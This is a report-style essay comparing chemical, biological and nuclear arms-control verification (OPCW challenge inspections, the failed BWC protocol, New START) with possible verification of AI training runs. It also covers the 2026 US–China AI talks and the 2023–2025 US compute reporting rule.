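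Afterwards the inspectors go through their preliminary findings with the host. Within ten days they write a report, which may contain only facts that bear on compliance. The host can attach comments before the report goes to the director-general.

In 2025 the OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries: 11 at Schedule 1 facilities, 49 at Schedule 2, 10 at Schedule 3 and 130 at other chemical plants. It planned sampling and analysis on only six missions that year, according to *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025). Roughly 5,000 sites worldwide are subject to inspection, so at that rate the average site would be inspected about once every 25 years, although Schedule 1 and 2 sites are inspected much more often. The OPCW planned 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but in March 2026 the director-general warned that poor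 security, travel costs and restrictions in several countries might keep it from completing the 2026 plan.

At that rate, routine inspections can't catch many violations by surprise. They give companies a reason to keep accurate records and show the OPCW what normal plants look like. A state that wants to make nerve agent would in any case do it at a site it hasn't declared.

### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

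The treaty provides for challenge inspections of undeclared sites. Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the OPCW, calls them the most significant aspect of the treaty.

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. It sends the request to the director-general and the Executive Council at the same time, with the reasons for its suspicion. It can withhold the exact location until shortly before the inspection team arrives.

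The council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and may do so only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it takes the votes of three-quarters of all members, or 31 of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Otherwise the inspection goes ahead. The IAEA's special inspections, by contrast, need the state's agreement.

*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives the timetable for inspecting an undeclared site, counted from the inspection team's arrival in the country.

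| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The host learns which site the team will inspect |
| By hour 12 | The host starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| By hour 24 | The host accepts the perimeter in the request or proposes another that contains all of it |
| By hour 36 | The host brings the team to the perimeter, where inspectors watch the exits and may sample air, soil and waste water |
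| By hour 108 | The host lets the team inside; if the two sides still disagree on the perimeter 72 hours after the team reached it, the host's version stands |
| Up to 84 hours in total | The inspection, unless the host agrees to extend it |

A host with 12 hours' warning can therefore keep inspectors outside for five days. The treaty's drafters accepted this delay because making nerve agent leaves traces that are hard to remove, and because inspectors watch the gates.

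An ordinary OPCW visit in Syria showed that possible evidence can disappear before inspectors arrive. In August 2025 the OPCW learned of 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo that might have been chemical weapons, and it asked the authorities to keep them in place. Security problems delayed the visit until 27 January 2026. When inspectors arrived, Syrian officials told them the cylinders were gone. The next day, officials said that someone had removed the cylinders on 24 December and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard.

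Monitoring a site's exits would be less useful for AI, because a model fits on a small drive and the Chemical Weapons Convention exempts people leaving the site, and their private cars, from inspection. The developer could also erase logs during the five days between notice of an inspection and access to the site. An AI inspection regime would have to secure the logs before the host knew an inspection was coming, which in practice means recording them continuously.

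### Managed access

Once inside, the inspectors negotiate with the host over what they may see. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical analysis to testing for listed chemicals or their breakdown products. It can also let inspectors pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of giving them a full tour, or in exceptional cases admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

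The host must still allow as much access as it can, subject to any constitutional limits on searches, so an inspection in the US may require a warrant. If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way, such as by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It may not use these rights to hide a violation.

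These rules assume that the secrets and the evidence are in different places. They often are at a chemical plant, where inspectors can still swab a pipe after the host has covered a computer screen. In a data centre the computers hold both, so a host that covered them all would leave little to inspect. The limit on chemical analysis is the more promising model for AI, because the instrument examines the whole sample but reports only whether it contains a listed substance. A device that reported only whether a training run had exceeded its declared compute would work in a similar way.

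The director-general gets a preliminary report within 72 hours of the team's return and a final one within 30 days. The final report also describes how well the host cooperated. The Executive Council then considers whether the state broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused the procedure.

### Why no one has used it

As far as the public record shows, no member has ever requested a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) argue in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that this is because states don't challenge a violator backed by a great power. Syria fits this explanation, since Russia protected Bashar al-Assad's government for years, but Russia would have needed 30 other votes on the council to stop a challenge inspection there. It could have protected Syria afterwards with its veto at the UN Security Council.

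The risk to the accuser probably matters at least as much. The request has to include the information behind the suspicion, which may reveal a spy or a satellite's abilities. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish or malicious, and the council can consider making the accuser pay for an abusive request. The accused may also retaliate with its own inspection request.

States also have milder options. Under the treaty's clarification procedure, a member can question another through the Executive Council and must get an answer within ten days. In 2025 Benin, Chad and Mauritania used it to ask Sudan about alleged chemical attacks. Ukraine has asked the OPCW for technical help, and the OPCW reports that laboratories found the riot-control agent CS in samples from the front. Special OPCW teams have worked in Syria for more than a decade. Most of these cases concerned the use of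 chemicals rather than a suspicious factory, and the treaty has separate rules for investigating use.

Challenge inspections may also have gone unused because the threat of one deters cheating. Syria is evidence against this, because it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 knowing about challenge inspections and still hid much of its programme. The OPCW has reported 26 unresolved issues in Syria's declarations since 2014 and had settled only seven by March 2026. It has yet to visit most of the more than 100 locations that may have been involved in the programme.

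Syria faced mild consequences for violating the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty lets members suspend a violator's rights, recommend collective measures and refer grave cases to the UN. Members suspended some of Syria's rights and privileges in 2021, but the OPCW got wide access in the country only after Assad fell in December 2024.

The challenge inspection procedure is unusually strong on paper, but its weakness is that only a government, not the OPCW's own staff, can start it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would model an AI inspectorate on the OPCW but let anomalies in monitoring data trigger a challenge inspection automatically.

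### Keeping what inspectors learn

Companies that admit inspectors want to know how their information will be handled. The treaty's Confidentiality Annex lets a state mark anything it supplies as confidential, and the director-general must also treat other information as confidential if a leak could do damage. The OPCW sorts confidential information into three levels (restricted, protected and highly protected) and shows it only to staff who need it.

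The annex also limits what information leaves the site. Inspectors may ask only for what they need and may not record unrelated things they happen to see. They should remove as little confidential information as possible, and plans or photographs that concern a single plant can stay locked up there. Where possible, the OPCW stores data in a form that doesn't directly identify the plant.

Inspectors must never disclose what they learned, even after they leave the OPCW. They also sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after their employment ends. A state learns at least 30 days in advance who will get clearance to see its secrets. If someone leaks information, the director-general must investigate and can discipline them, and in serious cases can waive the inspector's immunity so that a court can try them. The OPCW accepts no liability, so a company can't recover its losses from it.

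A chemical company may find that tolerable, but an AI developer could lose its main product in one leak. Staffing adds to the risk of leaks. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of OPCW and IAEA inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI companies. The OPCW also limits staff to seven years, and an AI inspector who had to leave under the same rule would probably join a competitor of the companies they had inspected.

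The OPCW must also guard against hackers. It blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails between October 2025 and March 2026 and stopped an advanced malware campaign. It warns that a successful attack of this kind could expose confidential information. An agency that held details of every large AI cluster would attract at least as much attention from hackers, which is a good reason to keep as much of that information as possible on the host's premises.

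### The protocol that failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran a very large weapons programme, which Russia acknowledged in 1992. Members began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995, and in March 2001 the chairman of the talks, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, presented a compromise text.

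Under Tóth's text, states would have declared their biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories, vaccine plants and some other work with dangerous microbes. A new organisation would have given two weeks' notice and sent small teams to randomly chosen sites for about two days, and the host would have decided what they saw. A member that suspected a violation could have asked for a more thorough investigation of a facility, but a majority of the executive council would have had to approve it, whereas under the chemical treaty a requested inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it.

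In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the US could not accept the text and that further drafting would not make it acceptable. The US had three main objections.

One objection to routine visits was that they could expose commercial secrets. A drug company may spend years developing the microbe that makes its product, and a swab from a fermenter can pick up living cells that a competitor could grow. The American drug industry's trade association opposed routine visits throughout the talks. The second objection was that visits to biodefence laboratories could show an enemy which diseases American troops had no protection against.

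The third objection was that the inspections wouldn't work. The same fermenters can make vaccines or weapons, a small vial is enough to start production, and a crew can sterilise the equipment before inspectors arrive. Some of the microbes occur naturally, so a positive sample may prove little. A secret Pentagon project gave this objection some support. Around 2000, a defence agency built a small germ plant in Nevada from ordinary commercial equipment to learn whether anyone could detect such a plant.

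Several governments had tested the idea. Britain ran practice inspections at its own sites, Canada and the Netherlands tried one at a vaccine plant, and Britain and Brazil held a joint exercise. The organisers mostly reported that a team could learn a good deal from interviews, records and equipment without taking trade secrets. But the hosts were honest and cooperative, so the exercises tested whether companies could tolerate a visit and gave little evidence of whether inspectors would catch a cheat. A less friendly trial took place in 1994, when Russian officials visited American sites belonging to the drug company Pfizer under a separate agreement with the US and Britain. They treated one site, a former wartime germ-weapons plant, as suspicious, and the visit hardened the industry's opposition.

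The protocol's defenders answered each point. Graham Pearson, a former head of Britain's chemical and biological defence establishment, argued that host control and managed access would protect both companies and biodefence work. Declaring biodefence projects would also have reassured other countries, which could easily mistake a project like the Nevada plant for a weapons programme. On detection, defenders said that a cheat would have to maintain a convincing cover story through repeated visits. Barbara Hatch Rosenberg of the Federation of American Scientists added that American negotiators had weakened the inspections that Washington then called too weak.

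Iraq offers evidence for both sides. UN inspectors visited its main germ-weapons factory, Al Hakam, in 1991 and failed to recognise it. In 1995 they used trade records to trace imports of tonnes of growth medium, far more than Iraq's hospitals could have used, and Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons. The inspectors, however, had powers from the Security Council that went well beyond those in the protocol.

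Each of the American objections was sound, but no protocol could have met them all, because inspectors who see less also detect less. The US proposed no inspection system to replace the protocol, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectorate.

### Which industry AI resembles

AI has fewer sites to inspect than either the chemical or the biological field. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors for roughly 5,000 sites, and far more places have equipment for growing microbes. The clusters able to train a leading model probably number in the dozens. If there were 50, inspectors making 200 visits a year could visit each one four times. This advantage would shrink if the compute threshold fell.

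AI is much closer to biotechnology than to the chemical industry in how quickly a thief can use stolen secrets. Someone who steals a chemical process still has to build a plant and learn to run it, which takes years. A stolen microbe can be grown in a fermenter, and a stolen model runs on any suitable set of chips within hours. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that sarin has no civilian use, while one cluster can train both medical models and cyberweapons. They don't mention biology, but fermenters also have both civilian and weapons uses.

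The chemical and drug industries also took opposite sides. American chemical manufacturers advised the negotiators for years, and in 1997 they urged the Senate to ratify the treaty. They wanted to distance themselves from chemical weapons and protect their sales. The treaty bans trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members from three years after it took effect, so American companies would have lost customers abroad if the US had stayed out. The biological protocol gave drug companies no comparable reason to accept inspectors.

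An AI treaty could allow only its members to buy advanced chips. TSMC makes about 90% of these chips, so the rule would be easier to enforce than most trade bans. A developer would have to weigh the risk of a leak from inspections against the loss of its hardware supply. Chip sales would also give inspectors a figure outside the host's control to compare with its declarations, much as import records did in Iraq.

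## New START and the US–China talks on AI

The US and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, checked compliance with their nuclear agreements without an agency like the IAEA or the OPCW. Each sent its own inspectors to the other's bases and decided for itself whether the other was complying. A side that found a violation could complain, retaliate or leave. An AI agreement between the US and China would probably also start without an international agency to check compliance.

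### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States asked for seven. The two sides needed inspections because seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Inspectors would have gone to the origin of a suspicious tremor and looked for traces of an explosion.

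The number of inspections affected the chance of catching a secret test. As an illustration, if instruments recorded 70 unexplained tremors in the Soviet Union in a year and five were secret tests, seven random inspections would have a 42% chance of reaching at least one of the tests, and three would have a 20% chance. Better instruments would raise both chances by leaving fewer tremors unexplained. Improvements in seismology were part of the reason the US had already come down from the 20 inspections it wanted in 1960. Each inspection would also send a group of foreigners, any of whom might be spies, to a remote part of the country.

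Daley reads both governments' numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. Neither number came from a seismologist, and the two governments never agreed on one. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could monitor from outside the other's territory. It did not ban underground tests, which both countries went on conducting for more than 25 years.

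An explosion in a large underground cavity produces a much weaker tremor, so American opponents of a full test ban could reasonably argue that a cheat might hide one that way. In practice, this depended on the geology and on digging the cavity unnoticed. Opponents assumed conditions that suited the cheat, while supporters stressed the difficulties. Daley expects the same dispute over compute thresholds, with critics treating every imaginable way of hiding a training run as proof that nobody can verify an agreement.

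The United States and the Soviet Union did resolve a later dispute, over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974. The treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the two sides disagreed about how to estimate an explosion's size from its seismic waves, and the United States accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. In 1988 each let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site. Two years later they agreed on rules that allowed on-site measurement of any test planned above 50 kilotons. The margin was useful because an explosion can turn out larger than planned. An AI agreement could similarly require monitoring of training runs that are planned to be well below its limit, since a developer can decide to train for longer.

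Panda and McKeon want AI specialists to begin technical work of this kind now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. Daley points to the international Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas for monitoring nuclear tests before diplomats put them into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, perhaps starting with separate national exercises.

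### Notice of a missile launch

In its first few minutes, a long-range missile test can look like the start of a nuclear war. Under a 1988 agreement, the US and Russia notify each other at least 24 hours before they launch any intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads should land, and it remains valid for four days in case the launch is delayed. Duty officers send it between special centres in Washington and Moscow.

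These launch notices work without inspection. Both countries have satellites that detect launches within moments, so a false notice would soon be exposed. An accurate notice tells the people monitoring for launches what to expect. Neither side gives up much by sending one, and a launch without notice would cause the alarm that both want to avoid.

A notification is useful only if it reaches the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket to study the northern lights, having told Russia and other countries beforehand. The message never reached the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible missile attack. President Boris Yeltsin's aides then brought him the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike.

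In September 2024, China fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. It had a launch-notification agreement with Russia, signed in 2009, but none with the US. It still gave Washington some warning, which the Pentagon welcomed. This is a weak precedent for China notifying the US of a sensitive event without a treaty obliging it to.

Notice of a training run would be harder to rely on than notice of a missile launch. A satellite can show that a data centre is drawing power, but the same cluster also draws power when it answers customers' questions. If China announced four large runs in a year and carried out six, American officials might never notice the other two. Launch notices can be checked without inspectors because a launch is easy to detect. Notices of training runs would need another form of verification, such as trustworthy records from the cluster.

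### How New START worked

The US and Russia signed New START in 2010, and it took effect in February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also limited each side to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not.

New START counted each bomber as one warhead, although some can carry many more. Bombers aren't normally kept loaded with nuclear weapons, so an inspector would have found none to count. The negotiators gave up some accuracy for a number that both sides could check. Panda and McKeon call definitions and mechanics "really annoying (and critical)", and people who have to decide which computation belongs to a training run will face similar choices.

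Twice a year the two sides exchanged a database that listed their missiles, launchers and bombers and where each was based. Between exchanges, each side notified the other when it moved, converted or destroyed any of these, usually within five days. They also gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the factory. Every missile and bomber carried a unique identifier, a code of letters and numbers that its owner assigned and entered in the database.

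The identifiers made cheating harder. If a missile was listed at one base in the database but inspectors read its code at another, the owner had to explain why it had sent no notification. A missile whose code was not in the database was a violation anywhere, so inspectors could detect cheating without counting the whole arsenal. A register of AI chips could work the same way, although a single cluster of 100,000 chips has over 140 times as many items to track as the number of deployed missiles and bombers New START allowed each side.

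Under New START, each side could make 18 inspections a year. Up to ten were at bases with deployed weapons, and up to eight were at places such as storage sites and repair plants.

1. The visiting side gave at least 32 hours' notice that a team was coming, without naming the base.
2. The team landed at an agreed airport and only then named the base. The host had to stop moving missiles and launchers there and take the team to the site, normally within a day.
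3. Officers at the base told the inspectors which missiles were there and how many warheads each one carried.
4. The inspectors chose one missile, and the host opened its front section. The host could put covers over the warheads to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them.
5. The inspectors compared their count with the number declared for that missile. If the host said that an object under a cover was not nuclear, they could check it with a radiation detector.
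6. The team wrote a report and recorded anything it could not resolve. A joint commission of the two governments discussed disputes, but nobody could impose a ruling.

Inspectors checked only one missile per visit, but the host had declared the number of warheads on every missile at the base before it knew which one they would pick. If a fifth of its missiles carried more warheads than declared, ten random picks would have an 89% chance of hitting at least one of them. The small sample worked because the declarations were so detailed. If a state had declared only its national total, it could have explained away almost any single count.

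The two sides also promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means, such as spy satellites. Satellites could count silos and submarines, which are large and hard to move in secret, but could not show what was under a missile's nose cone, so inspectors checked that in person.

By early 2023 the US State Department had counted 328 inspections and more than 25,000 notifications under New START, or nearly six notifications a day. All the inspections took place before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020. They averaged about 36 a year, so both sides had used almost their entire allowance.

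### Suspension and expiry

The inspections never resumed. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia barred them, complaining that Western sanctions and flight bans kept its own inspectors from reaching the US. On 21 February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He objected to admitting Americans to Russian nuclear bases while, he said, the West was helping Ukraine to attack them. Iran's government later made much the same argument about the IAEA.

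New START had a procedure for withdrawal but none for suspension, and the US called Putin's suspension legally invalid. The US then withheld its own half-yearly data and stopped most of its notifications. Neither country could appeal to a judge, so withholding information in return was the main penalty available within the treaty. This penalty works only on a government that wants the other side's information more than it wants to keep its own secret.

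Russia said it would keep to the treaty's limits and continue to send launch notices under the 1988 agreement. The notices were easy to continue because they protected Russia as much as the US and didn't require Russia to let anyone into its bases. Without inspections, however, the US became less sure that Russia was observing the limits. In early 2025 the State Department could say only that Russia had probably stayed close to the warhead limit during 2024 and might have gone slightly over it at times.

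In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year after the treaty ended if the US did the same. The offer did not include inspections. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling on the US government to prepare for a slowdown. According to a summary by the think tank IFP, they wanted the government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The letter did not commit their employers. IFP itself recommends using the government's AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

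American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month Xi Jinping visited Donald Trump in Washington. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits.

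*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts, which differed even on the name of the dialogue. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, and said the next exchange would take place "by November". Beijing called it the AI Dialogue and said "in November".

The incident channel is the closest thing the two countries have to notification on AI, but it is for reporting after something has gone wrong, whereas a launch notice is sent before the launch. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert. The 1995 Norwegian rocket incident is a good reason to settle the staffing first. The article also cites Christopher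 LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one government could mistake the other's technical accident for an attack.

Some people in Beijing want more detailed rules. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, proposed an agenda for the November talks in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China–US AI talks will discuss"). It wants the two sides to agree first on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and then on which incidents each must report, how quickly, with what information, and what follows if one fails to report. These are sensible questions for a training-run notice as well, but the article applies them only to incidents.

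The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi called for coordination on security risks and for AI to remain under human control. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the most specific result, an agreement that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

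Five days later, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What the China–US AI dialogue should discuss next"; Caixin, 2026) still described the next round as set for November. It proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

Nothing the two governments have announced requires either of them to give notice of a training run, declare a cluster or admit an inspector. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions also has no announced means of verification, and it would be very hard to check, because each government would have to know who or what gave an order inside the other's command system.

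### From a shared goal to a claim someone can check

On the day the Caixin article appeared, the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit organisation, published a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that governments agree on goals, such as "Keep AI under human control", while verifiers need claims that evidence can support or refute. An example of such a claim is "This cluster performed no training run above 10^26 FLOP between March and May".

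Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives examples of claims that don't depend on a compute threshold. An operator might claim that the model running on certain chips has already passed agreed safety tests, or that a training run is using agreed code and data. Amodo is building tools to check claims like these, but wants companies and governments to tell it which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one.

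Shih and colleagues discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and treat the three as complementary. For the claim about the cluster, one approach may not be enough. Under oversight, auditors could read the operator's records and question its staff, much as New START inspectors questioned officers at a base, but they would also learn a lot that had nothing to do with the claim. A cryptographic proof could show that the records add up to less than 10^26 FLOP without revealing them. The proof would be worthless if the records were falsified, and evidence from the infrastructure, such as power use or measurements at the chips, could help show whether they are genuine.

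None of this is a negotiating text. Shih and colleagues say that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and industry. The mixed authorship does show that specialists from the two countries can at least describe the problem in the same terms, whereas the two governments use different names for their dialogue.

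Daley works through a more specific case, in which the US and China would have to declare in advance every training run above a set amount of compute and let the other side's monitors follow it. National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and cluster operators to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A jointly run secretariat would compare the records with lists of chips and ask for managed access if something looked wrong. Both countries could still train models of any size, but each would get warning of what the other was doing. Daley thinks this is easier to agree on than a limit.

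The records would reveal more than is needed to answer the question. Even from a series of totals, an analyst might learn how often a company runs experiments, how reliable its chips are and how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power for a war, and AI makes analysts better at this. A government that fears such analysis will release less data. Its rival will then become less certain and ask for more, which will confirm the first government's fear. Better monitoring technology could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

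Daley's remedy is what he calls filterability. The system should separate the answer to the inspectors' question from all other information, and the inspected side should be able to verify what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. New START did this with very simple covers, which the host placed over its own warheads, and the host could see that inspectors were learning the warhead count and little more. Daley admits that it is still conjecture whether anyone can build an equivalent for data centres that would hold up against a hostile state.

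*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is more optimistic. It reviews three types of nuclear agreement and concludes that, with preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI treaties could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before. The preparation would include developing secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets. Governments would also set up an incomplete system early, with enough legal authority to close its gaps quickly once they had the political will. This seems a good plan for the technical gaps, but New START's verification system was about as complete as any between rivals and still stopped when one government withdrew its consent.

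### Why the two may not want a deal

The political objection is that the country in the lead has little reason to slow down or reveal its plans. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. At the summit, Trump also rejected global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

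Vice President JD Vance has said he doesn't know whether the US would consider pausing if the risks became intolerable, partly because China might carry on, according to AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*. Verification is meant to resolve that doubt by showing whether China had paused, but it couldn't make a pause attractive to a government that expects to win the race. Daley concedes that a country which believes a lead in AI will be lasting and decisive would have no incentive to join even his warning system. American and Russian negotiators had an easier starting point, since their arsenals were roughly equal and neither side expected a few more missiles to give it a decisive advantage.

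China has its own reasons for caution. It has long refused to join nuclear arms-control talks with the US and Russia, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller, and a weaker power loses more when it reveals exactly what it has. The same reasoning would apply to a country with fewer advanced chips. Asia Times reported before the September summit that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had sought the AI talks because it feared losing its lead. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), China's foreign ministry wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI but is willing to keep talking to the US directly.

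Even if governments were willing to accept verification, they would need people to carry it out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that many Chinese ministries, security agencies and technical bodies have a stake in AI, but none has clear authority to assess the risks of the most advanced models. An American expert with a question about a training run might find no counterpart authorised to answer it. Asia Society expects the talks to produce a loose set of technical and political channels over at least one to two years, and thinks a single arms-control treaty is unlikely.

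Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, suggests a less demanding course of "parallel" discussions and actions, in which each country deals with similar risks at home and the two compare methods. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* endorses the idea. This approach avoids most of the spying problem because no foreign inspector enters a data centre, but it gives neither side proof that the other has kept its promises. It could still prepare the way for a stricter agreement, since a government can't declare its companies' training runs to a rival until its own law requires the companies to report them.

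## The US reporting rule for large training runs, 2023–2025

No federal law requires American companies to report their training runs to the government, so the US has no official notices to exchange with China. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to collect reports on large training runs and large computing clusters. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, before the department had finished a permanent reporting rule.

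### What the order asked for

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. It gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from two groups (Federal Register, 2023). The first was companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or had shown an intent to do so. These are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The companies had to report their current and planned training, who held the finished model's weights (its parameters), how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. The second group was anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. They had to report its location and computing power.

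The order set interim thresholds of 10^26 operations for a training run and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the training threshold was 10^23 operations.

The main threshold was well above the compute used to train the models of the day. Nearly a year later, Commerce still thought it exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, which xAI released a month after Trump revoked the order, was among the first public models to pass the threshold.

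### What companies reported

Commerce sent out a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline for doing so. *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests* reports that the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said at Stanford that the survey would require companies "to share with us every time they train a new large language model". Commerce later described the survey as a pilot, although Raimondo's words suggested a continuing duty, and the rule that would have made reporting regular came only in September.

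The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* reports that Commerce had collected initial responses from major developers and compute providers. The responses are confidential, and the public record does not show how many companies replied or whether any declared a run above 10^26. Because the threshold was so high, officials probably learned more about planned runs and existing clusters than about finished models.

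### The proposed rule

On 9 September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs American export controls, proposed a permanent reporting system. BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) presented it as a way to learn about the abilities and security of the most advanced models. The full proposal, published two days later in the Federal Register (2024), kept the order's main threshold and changed some of the others.

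| | Order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Over 10^26 operations | The same |
| Run on biological sequences | Over 10^23 operations | The same, but in a separate survey |
| Cluster's peak speed | 10^20 operations per second | Over 10^20, "without sparsity" |
| Cluster's network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster's location | A single data centre | No such condition |

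"Without sparsity" excludes the higher speed that chips reach by skipping some multiplications by zero. Chip makers often advertise that speed, so without the phrase, two owners of identical clusters could report figures that differ by a factor of two. However, the rule didn't say whether to count operations on 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Developers can train with either, and an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so the cluster threshold could mean 100,000 H100s using 16-bit numbers or 50,000 using 8-bit numbers.

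Dropping the single-building condition was a clear improvement, because a company could otherwise have avoided reporting by splitting a cluster between two neighbouring buildings. But the faster network requirement weakened the rule. It excluded older clusters with 200-gigabit links, and a company could have avoided reporting by buying slower links and accepting some loss of speed.

The rule defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, including later fine-tuning, which is broader than Heim's proposal to count only pre-training. But the threshold applied to each run, and the rule did not require developers to add successive runs together. A developer could have trained a model with 9×10^25 operations, stopped, and called the next 9×10^25 a new run. BIS might have rejected that reading, but only if it had found out about the runs.

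Reporting would have worked like this:

1. Four times a year, on the 15th of January, April, July and October, a company emails BIS if it has performed a run above the threshold or acquired a large cluster in the past quarter, or plans to do either in the next six months.
2. BIS replies with questions, and the company has 30 days to answer.
3. If BIS finds a filing incomplete, the company has 14 days to correct it. If BIS only wants something clarified, the company has seven days and can ask for more time.
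4. A company with nothing new to report has to confirm this for seven quarters in a row, after which it can stop.

The questions would have covered the same topics as the order: planned and current training, security, ownership of the weights, red-team results, and other information about safety or national security. BIS expected the rule to affect at most 15 companies and to require 5,000 hours of work a year from them in total. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's time.

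The reporting duty depended more on nationality than on location. It covered American citizens, American companies and their foreign branches, and individuals located in the US. A foreign company that rented American chips could fall outside it. Biden's order addressed that case separately by telling the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models.

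When a developer rented its chips, the cloud company would have reported the cluster and the developer would have reported the training run, so BIS could have compared the two reports. That is the beginning of compute accounting, but BIS would have been comparing only paperwork, because the rule did not provide for anyone to visit a data centre, read a power meter or look at a log. The rule also gave BIS no power to delay a run it found worrying.

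### A quarterly report and a 12-day run

A cluster at the rule's threshold performs 10^20 operations per second at its theoretical peak. Dividing the training threshold by that speed gives

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days.

Even at 40% utilisation the run takes only 29 days, much less than a quarter.

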